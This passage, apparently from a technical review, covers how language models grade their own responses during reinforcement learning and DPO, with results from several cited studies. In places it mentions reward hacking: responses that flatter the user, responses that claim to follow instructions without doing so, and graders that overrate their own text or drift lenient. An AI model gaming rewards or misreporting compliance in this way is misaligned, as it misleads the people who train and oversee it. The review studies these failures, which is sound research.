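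The policy was Command R7B, a small Cohere model that had already had extra training on mathematics and programming. It trained for 500 steps, with 256 responses in each batch, and was tested on IFEval, whose 541 prompts use the same 25 constraint types. It scored 73.89% before this training and 88.92% after training with the code itself as the reward, which gives an idea of what a perfect grader and checklist could achieve.

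They first measured the graders, GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B, on responses from the untrained policy.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, overall verdict (p) | 0.477 | 0.552 |
| Sensitivity, per criterion (p′) | 0.873 | 0.860 |
| Specificity, overall verdict (q) | 0.662 | 0.709 |
| Specificity, per criterion (q′) | 0.717 | 0.712 |

Sensitivity was much higher when the graders judged each criterion separately, so the theorem's condition for complete responses holds easily. When the 20B model judged whole responses, it rejected more than half of those that met every constraint. Specificity hardly changed, and with either method the graders accepted between 28% and 34% of what they should have rejected.

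The figures are less favourable for incomplete responses. For a four-criterion instruction and the 20B grader's accuracy, the right-hand side of the second condition, 1 − q, is about 0.34. The left-hand side is about 0.25 if the response meets one criterion, so the condition holds, but about 0.40 if it meets two, so the condition fails. If it meets three, m² alone is about 0.53, so adding criteria could not make the condition hold unless the grader became more accurate. The guarantee is therefore weakest for near misses, which earn the most partial credit.

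Dash and colleagues report that 81.5% of the sampled responses satisfied a related condition, which considers only systematic error, not noise. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because, with their figures, a response that misses any constraint can satisfy the condition only if it meets less than a tenth of its constraints. Nearly all of the 81.5% must therefore have met every constraint or almost none.

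They then trained the policy with each kind of reward and compared the IFEval scores:

| Grader | Checklist | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.20 | 80.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.00 | 85.58 |

The checklist scored 3.4 points higher than the overall verdict with the smaller grader, but 0.58 points lower with the larger one. The second difference is about three of the 541 prompts, which is too small to mean much. This fits the idea that splitting up the judgement helps most when the grader is unreliable. Shan and Shao cite other work in which smaller graders needed more precise criteria than larger ones did. Both graders were external, so the result doesn't show how a checklist performs when the policy grades itself.

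The larger grader worked surprisingly well with overall verdicts, given that its sensitivity was only 0.552. Dash and colleagues suggest that some of its apparent mistakes were reasonable. In their example, a prompt asks for two science fiction books and a set closing phrase. A response that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the code's checks, but a grader judging the whole response might reject it because these are political fiction. The code counts that as a wrong rejection, although it may be useful in training. The accuracy figures also come from checklists of the true constraints, while the policy trained on checklists that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, which may be harder to grade against.

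Ren and colleagues provide some evidence from softer constraints. They used QwQ-32B to grade either each constraint separately or the whole instruction at once, with training data in which about 60% of the constraints were soft. Separate grading matched human rankings of responses only slightly better, but the model trained with it scored 2.6 points higher on IFEval, 1 point higher on CFBench and 5.3 points higher on FollowBench. The last two benchmarks include soft constraints. Separate grading took only about 10% longer in their timing test with four constraints. QwQ-32B is a fairly strong grader, so the advantage of a checklist may last longer on mixed constraints than the GPT-OSS-120B result suggests.

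Motwani and colleagues got mixed results for creative writing. They trained one model on comparisons that used the full list of criteria from the start, and another on separate comparisons for each criterion, adding a new criterion every 100 steps. On one benchmark, the second model's stories beat the untrained model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the first. On another, the first model scored higher, 82.0 to 80.9. Because the second model's criteria also changed during training, the difference can't be attributed to separate grading alone.

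## Training on preference pairs that the model ranks itself

GRPO needs fresh grades before every update. An older approach, called offline training, does no grading while the weights change. The model first writes and grades a large batch of responses. A program then uses the grades to form pairs of a better and a worse response, and DPO trains the model on the stored pairs.

### Feedback from written principles

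*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model following written principles could replace some of the people who compare responses. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted an assistant that avoids harmful answers without collecting human labels for harm, so they wrote 16 principles. The assistant produced two responses to a prompt. A second model, the feedback model, received the conversation, one principle picked at random, and the responses as options A and B. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label, so a 70% preference for A counted as 0.7 rather than 1. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones when the feedback model answered without writing out its reasoning.

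Bai and colleagues then trained a preference model on these labels, together with human labels for helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward. Neither the feedback model nor the preference model was the policy, so this isn't strict self-grading. An earlier stage came closer to it, because a model criticised and rewrote its own responses according to the principles, and the rewritten versions became training examples.

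### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues had the model they were training grade its own responses. They began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings. One set held 3,200 instructions with highly ranked responses, and the other held 1,630 examples of grading, each with a short justification and a score. A model wrote these grades, and the researchers kept only the grades that ranked the responses in the same order as people had.

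After training on both sets, each round went as follows:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, supplied new instructions, written in imitation of eight examples.
2. The model in training wrote four responses to each instruction.
3. The same model graded every response three times, and a program averaged the scores.
4. The best and worst responses became a pair, unless their scores tied.
5. DPO trained the model on the pairs, and the new version started the next round.

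The grading prompt adds up points to a maximum of five. A response earns one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the request, and answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being comprehensive, well organised and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth for being expert, engaging and tailored to the request. Before the model had seen any grading examples, it agreed with people about which of two responses was better 65.1% of the time with this additive prompt, and 26.6% with one that described five quality levels to choose from. In a run without grading examples, the scores tended to converge on 4, which left only 541 usable pairs for the first round of DPO, compared with 3,964 in the main run.

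For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the DPO loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × [(log π(w) − log π_ref(w)) − (log π(l) − log π_ref(l))])

Here π is the probability the model gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability under the fixed reference copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1 in these experiments, scales the difference. If the model and the reference copy start out identical, the bracket starts at 0 and the loss at about 0.69, and the loss falls as the bracket grows.

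The formula doesn't include the scores, so a pair scored 5 and 1 initially has the same influence on training as a pair scored 4.3 and 4.0. It also doesn't use the two middle responses, whereas GRPO would have used all four. The rejected response does help, though. When Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 responses with perfect scores to the ordinary training examples, without any rejected responses, the model didn't improve.

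The model was tested after training on the seed examples and again after each of two rounds of DPO. GPT-4 compared the model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests. Grading accuracy is the share of response pairs that the model ranked in the same order as people did.

| Stage | Win rate | Grading accuracy | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
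| Seed examples only | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| One round of DPO | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Two rounds of DPO | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but the length of the responses more than doubled. Graders tend to favour long responses, so length may account for part of the gain. In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers also preferred later models to a baseline without self-grading more often than they did earlier models.

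Two rounds of self-grading raised grading accuracy by only three percentage points, after examples filtered by human rankings had already lifted it from 65.1% to 78.7%. The nearest evidence on tone comes from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten. Over the two rounds, marks rose from 9.10 to 9.58 for writing and from 7.65 to 8.73 for role-play, but GPT-4 did not mark tone separately.

### Judging the judgements

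Those DPO pairs contained only responses, not grades, so the model had no direct training in grading after the seed examples. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from researchers at Meta, the University of California, Berkeley and New York University, adds a step in which the model judges its own judgements. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is much smaller but already follows instructions well, and first trained it on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples.

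For each prompt, the model wrote seven responses and graded each one 11 times. The response whose scores varied most went on to the new step. There, the model compared its judgements of that response two at a time, using the scoring rules, and chose the more accurate of each pair. It compared each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. A rating system like the one for chess players turned the results into a score for each judgement, and the best and worst judgements became a DPO pair. In the first two rounds, the model trained on these pairs as well as on pairs of responses.

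The researchers also changed how they picked responses, to keep the responses from getting longer. Suppose the refund letters score between 2.6 and 4.6, and the tolerance is 0.4, the value used in the final round. The shortest letter in the top 40% of that range, from 3.8 to 4.6, then becomes the preferred one, and the longest letter in the bottom 40%, from 2.6 to 3.4, becomes the rejected one. With this rule, average response length on AlpacaEval 2 stayed near 2,000 characters.

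After four rounds, the length-corrected win rate on that benchmark had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult questions, the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control achieved most of these gains, reaching 35.5% and 27.3%. Judging the judgements added about four points on the first benchmark and two on Arena-Hard, where the margin of error was also about two. Neither benchmark measures whether responses met particular soft constraints.

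The extra step also got worse quickly. When two judgements gave different scores, the model chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average grade it gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five after two rounds of this training, which left little room to tell good responses apart. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 62.8% to 66.6% by the second round, then fell back to 63.0% by the fourth.

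### Agreement between versions

Another weakness is that ordinary DPO treats every ranking as certain, even when the model can barely separate two responses. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by checking whether the previous round's model ranks the responses in the same order.

Their main method doesn't use a grading prompt. A response's reward is its log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the initial model. The current and previous versions each rank five responses this way, and the agreement rate C is the share of response pairs that both versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training then combines two DPO losses:

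loss = C × (loss with the best response preferred) + (1 − C) × (loss with the worst response preferred)

Suppose one version ranks four refund letters A, B, C, D and the other ranks them A, C, B, D. The two versions agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. If agreement also averaged 83% over all prompts, training would push the model towards an 83% preference for the best letter, whereas ordinary DPO would push it towards 100%.

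The rate applies to the whole dataset, so a doubtful pair gets the same treatment as a clear one. When Wang and colleagues gave each prompt its own rate, average accuracy after two rounds was 82.2%, compared with 83.4% for the shared rate. They suggest that the shared rate is a less noisy estimate because it is an average.

These figures come from four multiple-choice tests and a set of school mathematics problems, so they measure correctness, not style. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 80.2% at the start. With plain self-rewarding, it scored 80.7% after two rounds and 68.6% after five, compared with 82.7% after five rounds of CREAM. In a variant that did use a grading prompt, the model scored 77.2% after two rounds of plain self-rewarding and 80.6% when the agreement rate was added, close to its starting score.

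Successive versions of a model can also agree and both be wrong, because they share most of their training. If both mistakenly rank a polished letter above a warm one, CREAM will treat that ranking as reliable.

### What one score hides

Consider two replies to the refund instruction:

> Dear Tom, Thank you for your letter about the fishing net. We have been friends for six years, so I want to explain my decision clearly. The net broke because you stood on it. I do not give money back for that. I hope you understand. Yours sincerely, Anna

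> Tom, I can't give you the money for the net, sorry. Do you remember the big crab? You cried when we let it go and then I cried too. Come on Saturday and we can share my net. Anna

The colder letter could easily score higher under the five-point prompt, because it is orderly and gives a reason, and none of the five points is for tone. The fourth point even rewards an AI assistant's perspective, which is the wrong voice for a letter between old friends. If these were the best and worst letters of the batch, DPO would make the cold letter as a whole more likely, including its coldness. The stored pair would not show that the rejected letter was better on the one quality the sender had explicitly asked for.

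Building pairs for each criterion avoids this. The grader judges every letter on every criterion, and each pair matches a letter that passes a criterion with one that fails it. Anna's second letter is now preferred on warmth. Both letters are under 150 words, so the word limit produces no pair.

However, DPO still trains on whole letters. If a warm letter runs to 200 words and a cold one to 60, the pair for warmth favours the warm letter and the pair for length favours the cold one. Training on both pairs has the same effect as CREAM's formula with C at 0.5, and moves the model towards no preference between the two letters. Pairing letters that differ on one criterion and match on the rest is better, although the model may have to write many letters to produce such a pair. Even then, a grader that mistakes politeness for warmth will put the wrong letter first.

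*Constitutional AI* set a precedent by using a single principle for each comparison, though it then trained one preference model on all the comparisons together. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) uses similar matching for a style task. It trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 89 pairs of responses that differed in length by no more than 100 characters and on which a judge model gave the same answer twice. After training, the model's rating for "spokenness" rose from 2.06 to 3.67.

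### Why the grader changes only between rounds

In offline training, the weights from the start of a round grade all of that round's responses, and the preference pairs are stored before DPO changes those weights. An update therefore can't improve its own results by making the grading more lenient. Grading in bulk is also relatively efficient. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, likewise computes the reward from a copy of the model that stays fixed within the round. The drawback is that the pairs become outdated, since the model soon writes differently from the responses it is training on.

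The updated model grades the answers in the next round. Yuan and colleagues hoped this would improve the grader, but the effects of bad labels can carry over too. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted some of the labels on a safety task. After the first update, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points if the grader changed between rounds, and by 0.1 if it stayed frozen.

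As the model improves over repeated rounds, its worst responses improve too, so the contrast within each pair can shrink and make DPO less effective. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the gap in quality between preferred and rejected responses shrank ninefold over the rounds. They restored it by taking rejected responses from the initial model when those scored lower, and preferred responses from a briefly trained next version when those scored higher. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model then won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7% with plain self-rewarding and similar computation. This remedy has a drawback for soft constraints such as warmth, because a letter from the initial model may be worse in several ways at once, and the model then learns less about warmth in particular.

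## Reinforcement learning with the current policy as the grader

Online training avoids outdated preference pairs because the policy generates new responses at every step and receives grades for them before its weights change. With self-grading, the same weights generate and grade each response.

A policy can use the same weights for two jobs without grading its own answers. In *EvoRubric* (2026), one policy learns to write both responses and the criteria for judging them, but a frozen grader scores the responses. In the medical experiment by Ye and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group, the policy also gave the verdicts.

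### Training on physicians' criteria

The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, with positive points for things a good response should do and negative points for mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the conversations and tested it on the other 1,000, a difficult set called HealthBench Hard.

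Each training step went as follows:

1. The program took a snapshot of the current policy.
2. The snapshot wrote four responses to each of 32 conversations.
3. The same snapshot judged each response on one criterion at a time.
4. The program turned the verdicts into a score for each response.
5. GRPO used the scores to update the weights.

The score is:

S = (points for all the criteria the response meets) / (total of the positive points available)

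The program raises any result below 0 to 0. For example, one user asked in French whether tetanus boosters are due every five years or every ten, and whether theirs could wait, since they had no doctor nearby. A response could earn 8 points for clarifying which part of the world the user was in, because the advice varies. It would lose 6 points for giving the French rule on boosters after an injury without naming the country, and 8 for recommending a booster every three to five years. A response that made only the first mistake and didn't clarify the location would score −6/8, which becomes 0. One that clarified the location and made neither mistake would score 8/8, or 1.

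As in offline training, an update can't change the grades of the responses it is learning from, but a new snapshot of the model grades the responses in the next step. Training made ten passes through 4,000 conversations in batches of 32, or 1,250 steps, so the grader changed about 1,250 times. In Yuan and colleagues' offline method, the grader changed once between two rounds.

The model received no reward for its verdicts, so any change in its grading was a side effect of learning to answer. Ye and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

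### What self-grading added

The untrained model gave its own responses 0.288 on HealthBench Hard, while GPT-4.1 gave them 0.147, so an outside grader was essential for the final comparison. These are GPT-4.1's scores:

| Model | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen copy as grader | 0.446 |
| Trained with self-grading, temperature 0.6 | 0.486 |
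| Trained with self-grading, temperature 1.0 | 0.500 |

Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Ye and colleagues varied it only for grading and always generated responses at 1.0. Changing the grading temperature barely changed the untrained model's grading accuracy, and they report no repeat runs, so the gap between 0.486 and 0.500 could be chance.

The frozen copy produced 0.299 of the 0.353 gained by the best run, so most of the improvement didn't depend on self-grading. Self-grading added 0.04 to 0.05, which is still a good result for a change meant largely to save computing. The best score also beat the 0.462 listed for GPT-5, but the model had been trained on 4,000 conversations from the same benchmark, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model gives better medical advice in general.

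The physicians' work mattered. When the researchers replaced the 4,000 conversations with synthetic ones, self-grading still improved the model, but it scored lower than the model trained with a frozen grader on the original data. Ordinary training to imitate the benchmark's ideal responses lowered the model's score from 0.199 to 0.0004, with Kimi K2 as the grader and without the model's usual written reasoning. The criteria were evidently more useful for scoring the model's own attempts than the ideal responses were as text to copy.

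Ye and colleagues summarize the time saved as up to 30%, but the saving varied over the run. Early in training, self-grading cut the average step by 35%, from 390 seconds to 254. Near the end, when responses were longer, it cut the step by 25%, from 510 seconds to 381. Self-grading also freed the 32 processors that the frozen grader had used, half of the total, so each step took about a third as much processor time. Ye and colleagues warn that these gains depend heavily on how the software is set up.

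They also tracked the policy's agreement with physicians using macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria a response meets and how well it identifies those the response misses, so approving everything earns a poor score. Agreement didn't decline during self-grading, perhaps partly because criteria with negative points penalized indiscriminate approval. By the end, agreement was higher than the original model's on most medical themes. On two themes, global health and responding under uncertainty, it was above the physicians' weighted average.

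Ye and colleagues see a virtuous cycle, because grading ability changed along with response length and better grades should lead to better responses. The evidence for this is weak, since agreement with physicians also rose slightly in the run with the frozen grader, where the policy's grades were not used in training. Practice at answering medical questions may improve the model's grading of such answers, whichever model supplies the reward.

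### Longer and harder to read

Responses grew until they reached the limit of about 6,000 tokens, after 700 to 800 steps. The largest gains were in completeness and in attention to the user's circumstances. Communication quality, which covers whether a response is concise, clear and readable, got worse. This is probably the HealthBench measure closest to a constraint on style.

The trained model's answer about tetanus shows how this happens. It has fifteen numbered sections, three of which summarise what the user should do, followed by a "final answer". The other answer has four sections and a short summary. The long answer still does better on every listed criterion where the two differ.

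The scoring encourages the policy to write this way because a longer response has more chances to include something that earns points, while criteria on communication make up only about 6% to 9% of those in the test set. Raising negative scores to 0 can weaken the penalties further. In another example, a user typed a few words in Italian about how IVF scans and hormones differ in the United States. The trained model's response lost 5 points for a long table that would be awkward to read on a phone. But both that response and the one it was compared with had already lost 3 points for another fault, and neither met the only positive criterion listed. Under the training formula, both would score 0 with or without the table.

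Responses also became longer with the frozen grader, although they reached the limit later, so self-grading isn't the only cause. The choice of criteria matters with either grader. For the refund letter, tone is one criterion in four and code enforces the word limit, so the model would gain less from padding. A checklist with twenty questions about the letter's content and one about its warmth could well produce the same problem.

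### Adding a teacher's verdicts

Ye and colleagues also tried to improve the grader directly. They collected 1,000 of GPT-4.1's verdicts on whether a response met a criterion, and rewarded the model for matching them. Training on these verdicts alone raised Qwen3-8B's agreement with physicians from 0.627 to 0.651 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.670 to 0.684.

Ye and colleagues then mixed the teacher's verdicts with the 4,000 conversations. Qwen3-8B scored 0.380 on HealthBench Hard with the verdicts and 0.354 without them. Qwen3-32B graded these answers, so the scores can't be compared with those GPT-4.1 gave. The larger model did worse with the verdicts added. Ye and colleagues suspect that it could already grade well enough and that the second objective interfered with the first. They recommend the extra verdicts only for weaker models. But Qwen3-8B began repeating itself after about 600 training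 steps, and the run crashed.

### Learning to answer and judge together

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made judging a permanent part of training in *URPO*. They trained models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, on three kinds of data in one GRPO loop. For mathematics and programming problems, a program checked the answers. For questions that came with responses already ranked by people or other models, the policy scored the responses and was rewarded for putting them in the same order. For each open-ended instruction, the policy wrote eight responses and scored them all in a single grading prompt, and each response's score became its reward.

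The reward for ranking is Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two orderings:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (total number of pairs)

Four refund letters form six pairs. If the policy's scores order five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tied pairs count as neither right nor wrong, so a policy that gives every letter the same score gets a τ of 0.

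For the first 100 steps, the policy trained only on the checkable problems and the ranked responses. Lu and colleagues then added the open-ended instructions. They waited because they wanted the policy to be a reasonable judge before it trained on its own scores.

For comparison, they trained a separate grader on the ranked responses, froze it and used it to reward the same kind of policy. GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark of general requests. The mathematics score is the average of six tests. Each cell gives the result with the separate grader, then with self-grading.

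| Starting model | AlpacaEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2; 44.8 | 32.7; 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after instruction-tuning | 39.4; 42.4 | 31.6; 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.8; 39.3 | 39.8; 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning training | 36.2; 41.5 | 26.4; 27.4 |

Self-grading scored higher on general requests in every comparison, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. With Llama, reinforcement learning on the ordinary version of the model was unstable and performance collapsed, so the researchers switched to a version with more training in reasoning.

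However, the comparison changes two things at once. The self-grading policy learned from its own scores and also from the ranked responses, which the other policy never trained on, so part of the gain could come from that extra training. A better test would freeze a copy of the policy after the first 100 steps and use it as the grader, but Lu and colleagues didn't report such a test.

Their tests of judging ability are more informative. RewardBench measures how often a model picks the better of two responses when the right choice is known. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.2 before training. It reached only 62.4 when it trained on checkable problems and graded its own open-ended responses without the ranked responses. With ranked responses and open-ended instructions, it scored 84.7, slightly above the separate grader's 83.6. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model starting without instruction-tuning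 can't become a reliable judge from its own rewards alone.

Their headline judging score is 85.2, but that model trained without open-ended instructions and so never graded its own responses. The 84.7 is a better guide to how judging ability changes when a model also supplies its own rewards.

None of these experiments graded responses on individual criteria. Under the grading prompt, the policy gives each response one overall score, so a refund letter's warmth would count only if the policy happened to factor it into that score. AlpacaEval and the mathematics tests don't measure tone or theme separately either.

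### Kimi K2

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, graded its own responses to creative writing and other open-ended requests during training. The policy wrote several responses to a prompt, and the K2 critic ranked them by comparing them two at a time. In Ye and colleagues' approach, the model instead judges each response separately against criteria specific to the conversation. Comparing pairs forces the critic to prefer one response even if it would rate both as good.

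The critic worked from three groups of written principles, and only the third was specific to the request:

- **Core principles** applied to requests in general. One favoured clear and relevant responses, another favoured natural conversation with a suitable tone, and the third favoured objectivity without flattery.
- **Prescriptive rules** aimed to prevent reward hacking. A response could not open by praising the user or the question, and it could not explain why it was a good response.
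- **Human-written criteria** covered particular instructions.

Moonshot could make some of these mandatory, and the critic could weigh the rest against its own judgement. That freedom could matter for a warm letter between old friends, because the third core principle favours a respectful but neutral manner, which is sensible for an assistant but wrong here. A criterion written for the letter would have to outweigh that principle.

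Before reinforcement learning, the critic learned to judge from existing collections of ranked responses. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating it on the policy's latest attempts at tasks that a program could check. On a mathematics problem, for example, a program can reliably identify which of two answers is correct. These updates are meant to make the critic a better judge of essays too. They also train it on the kind of text the policy currently produces, while a frozen grader gets no such training.

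Moonshot didn't measure whether this transfer works, and the figures from Lu and colleagues support it only modestly. The policy they trained on both ranked responses and checkable problems scored 1.6 points higher on RewardBench than the separate grader, which they trained only on ranked responses. Nearly all of the difference came from difficult chat comparisons, where the policy scored 73.7 and the grader 63.8. On comparisons about reasoning, where practice at reasoning should have helped most, the policy scored about two points lower than the grader.

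Kimi K2 may not be self-grading in the strict sense, because it's unclear whether the same weights produced and graded the answers throughout training. Moonshot describes the model as judging its own outputs, but also refers to an actor and a critic, and to updating the critic.

The finished model had a win rate of 85% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, with a language model as judge, while six other models scored between 55% and 73%. Moonshot published no comparison with a version trained without the self-critique reward, so it is unclear how much of this result came from self-grading. Moonshot did acknowledge that the model may sound more certain than it should, because the rules discourage hedging and favour a single clear answer.

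A request like the refund letter might not have gone to the critic. For instructions with many constraints, Moonshot used code to check measurable requirements such as length, and a language model to judge the rest. Moonshot also checked for responses that claimed to follow the instructions but didn't.

Moonshot extended the general approach in a later model. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), language models also graded the work of coding and search agents on qualities such as the right level of detail, the look of their output and how strictly they followed instructions. The graders gave finer scores than pass or fail, and used several alternative sets of criteria to make reward hacking harder. The report doesn't establish whether these graders shared weights with the policy.

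### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek had used its own model for feedback before. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes having the model judge open-ended responses and vote on the result. On RewardBench, taking the majority of six judgements raised the model's average score from 87.0 to 89.6. The reasoning score rose most, from 84.3 to 89.2, while the score for ordinary chat stayed at 96.9.

DeepSeek (2026) went further with V4, released on 24 April, by having the policy grade its own answers on tasks that are hard to verify, which is self-grading in the strict sense. It calls the grader a generative reward model, meaning one that writes out an evaluation instead of just producing a number. Reinforcement learning trains the policy's grading as well as its writing, whereas in Ye and colleagues' main runs only the writing earned a reward.

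*DeepSeek-V4* argues that the model can use its full reasoning ability to grade, which should make the scores more robust and let it generalise from a few human annotations. This is plausible, and it resembles what Lu and colleagues found with ranked responses at a much smaller scale. But DeepSeek gives no figures for it, and its account of the method doesn't compare the model with a separate reward model or report how often the grades agree with people's. It also doesn't explain what counts as a correct grade during training, although the human annotations presumably determine this in some cases.

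DeepSeek used self-grading while training specialists in different domains with reinforcement learning. It then produced the released models by combining these specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists would give to each word. Any habits the specialists learned from grading themselves, good or bad, could have passed to the released models. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 50 times as many as Qwen3-32B, so Ye and colleagues' measurements are an uncertain guide to how reliable its grading remained.

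## How accurately a model grades, and how far it favours its own text

A model that grades its own letters can go wrong in three ways. It can make random errors, so that the same cold letter passes on one reading and fails on the next. It can be too lenient with every letter, whoever wrote it. Or it can have self-preference bias, overrating its own text more than other models' text. These faults affect training differently because GRPO trains the model on how responses to the same prompt compare.

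### Which errors cancel within a group

If a grader adds 0.2 to every letter's score, the group's average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that GRPO uses how far a response's true score is above its group's average, plus the grader's error on that response, minus the grader's average error on the group. An error that affects the whole group equally therefore cancels out. Random errors remain and can rank a cold letter above a warm one, but they are as likely to favour the warm letter in the next group, so they mostly slow learning down.

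*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested the effect of grading errors on programming problems by flipping verdicts at random. When the checker passed 5% of wrong programs and failed 5% of right ones, the policy's best average score on the unit tests was 0.892. The score was 0.869 with both error rates at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, where the verdicts are unrelated to whether a program is right. Most settings had only one run, so small differences mean little.

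Leniency cancels less neatly when the verdicts are yes or no. Suppose a strict grader passes 70% of warm letters and 20% of cold ones, and a more lenient grader passes 90% and 40%. The gap is 50 percentage points either way. But a grader that passes 99% and 80% has a gap of only 19 points, because there was little room left to pass more warm letters. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the general rule. On average, the advantage of a good response exceeds that of a bad one by:

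(1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The false-positive rate is the share of failures that the grader passes, and the false-negative rate is the share of successes that it fails. For the most lenient grader, the top line is 1 − 0.80 − 0.01, or 0.19. If a grader passed every letter, the gap would be zero and, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out, so would all the advantages.

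Grading errors that follow the model's own habits add up over training instead of averaging out. Suppose four letters differ only in warmth. Two are warm, one is curt, and the fourth uses polite office phrases that the model often writes and mistakes for warmth. Correct verdicts would give the letters advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the grader marks the fourth letter as warm, the advantages become +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and +0.58, so training makes the office phrases more likely. The grader will make the same mistake in the next group.

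*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied consistent errors by making a correct arithmetic checker misjudge answers that contained particular patterns. Some kinds of error only delayed training, while others made the policy plateau at lower performance or made training collapse.

### Accuracy on medical and general instructions

Before training Qwen3-32B, Ye and colleagues measured how well it and other models agreed with physicians on HealthBench. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709, Kimi K2 had 0.693, and Qwen3-32B had 0.670 with thinking on and 0.660 with it off. A coin flip would score about 0.5 at best. Physicians disagree among themselves, so even a very good grader would probably score well below 1.

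Qwen3-32B's score stayed between 0.668 and 0.671 at six temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, which removes nearly all random variation from its verdicts. Since that didn't make it more accurate, most of its mistakes are probably consistent, and asking the same question eight times would correct few of them.

On HealthBench Hard, the untrained Qwen3-32B gave its own responses 0.288, while GPT-4.1 gave them 0.147. Kimi K2, which hadn't written the responses, gave them 0.250, so much of the gap is general leniency rather than self-preference. Ye and colleagues attribute this to errors by weaker graders.

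Grading errors raise the average score of a response that fails most of its criteria, even when the grader is equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose a response meets 15 of 100 equally weighted criteria, and the grader gets a tenth of its verdicts wrong in each direction. On average it fails 1.5 of the 15 criteria that the response meets and passes 8.5 of the 85 that it misses, which raises the score from 15 to 22. Self-preference may account for some of the remaining gap between 0.288 and 0.250, but Qwen3-32B is also a slightly weaker grader than Kimi K2, and these figures can't separate the two causes.

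*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on instructions closer to the refund letter, using 3,486 individual criteria that covered content, form, quality and style. Scores are in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to criteria that a response meets and criteria that it misses, so guessing scores 50%. On the easier criteria, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65% and Qwen3-8B scored 82%. The harder criteria were those on which four strong graders still disagreed after considering each criterion separately. Qwen3-235B scored 64% on the harder criteria, compared with 90% on the easier ones, and GPT-4o scored 56%, down from 84%. OpenAI's o3 did best on the harder criteria with 85%, but it was one of the two models that had decided the reference verdicts. Small models like those in many self-grading experiments may be little better than chance on these harder criteria.

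Overall accuracy can also hide a grader's weakness at spotting failures, which are the most important thing for it to catch during training. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), responses met 555 of the 653 constraints, so a grader that marked every constraint as met would be right 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that graders with strong overall results weren't equally reliable on the rarer failures and near misses.

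In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model judge its own attempts at customer-service tasks. The model passed 17.3% of the failed attempts with a general grading prompt and 11.5% with criteria developed from attempts whose outcomes were known, a difference of three attempts. The two prompts did not differ significantly in their overall agreement with the true outcomes.

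### The self-preference ratio

To isolate self-preference, one has to compare a grader's mistakes on its own text with its mistakes on other models' text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this for yes-or-no criteria. Their ratio is:

(false-positive rate on the grader's own responses) / (average false-positive rate on unrelated models' responses)

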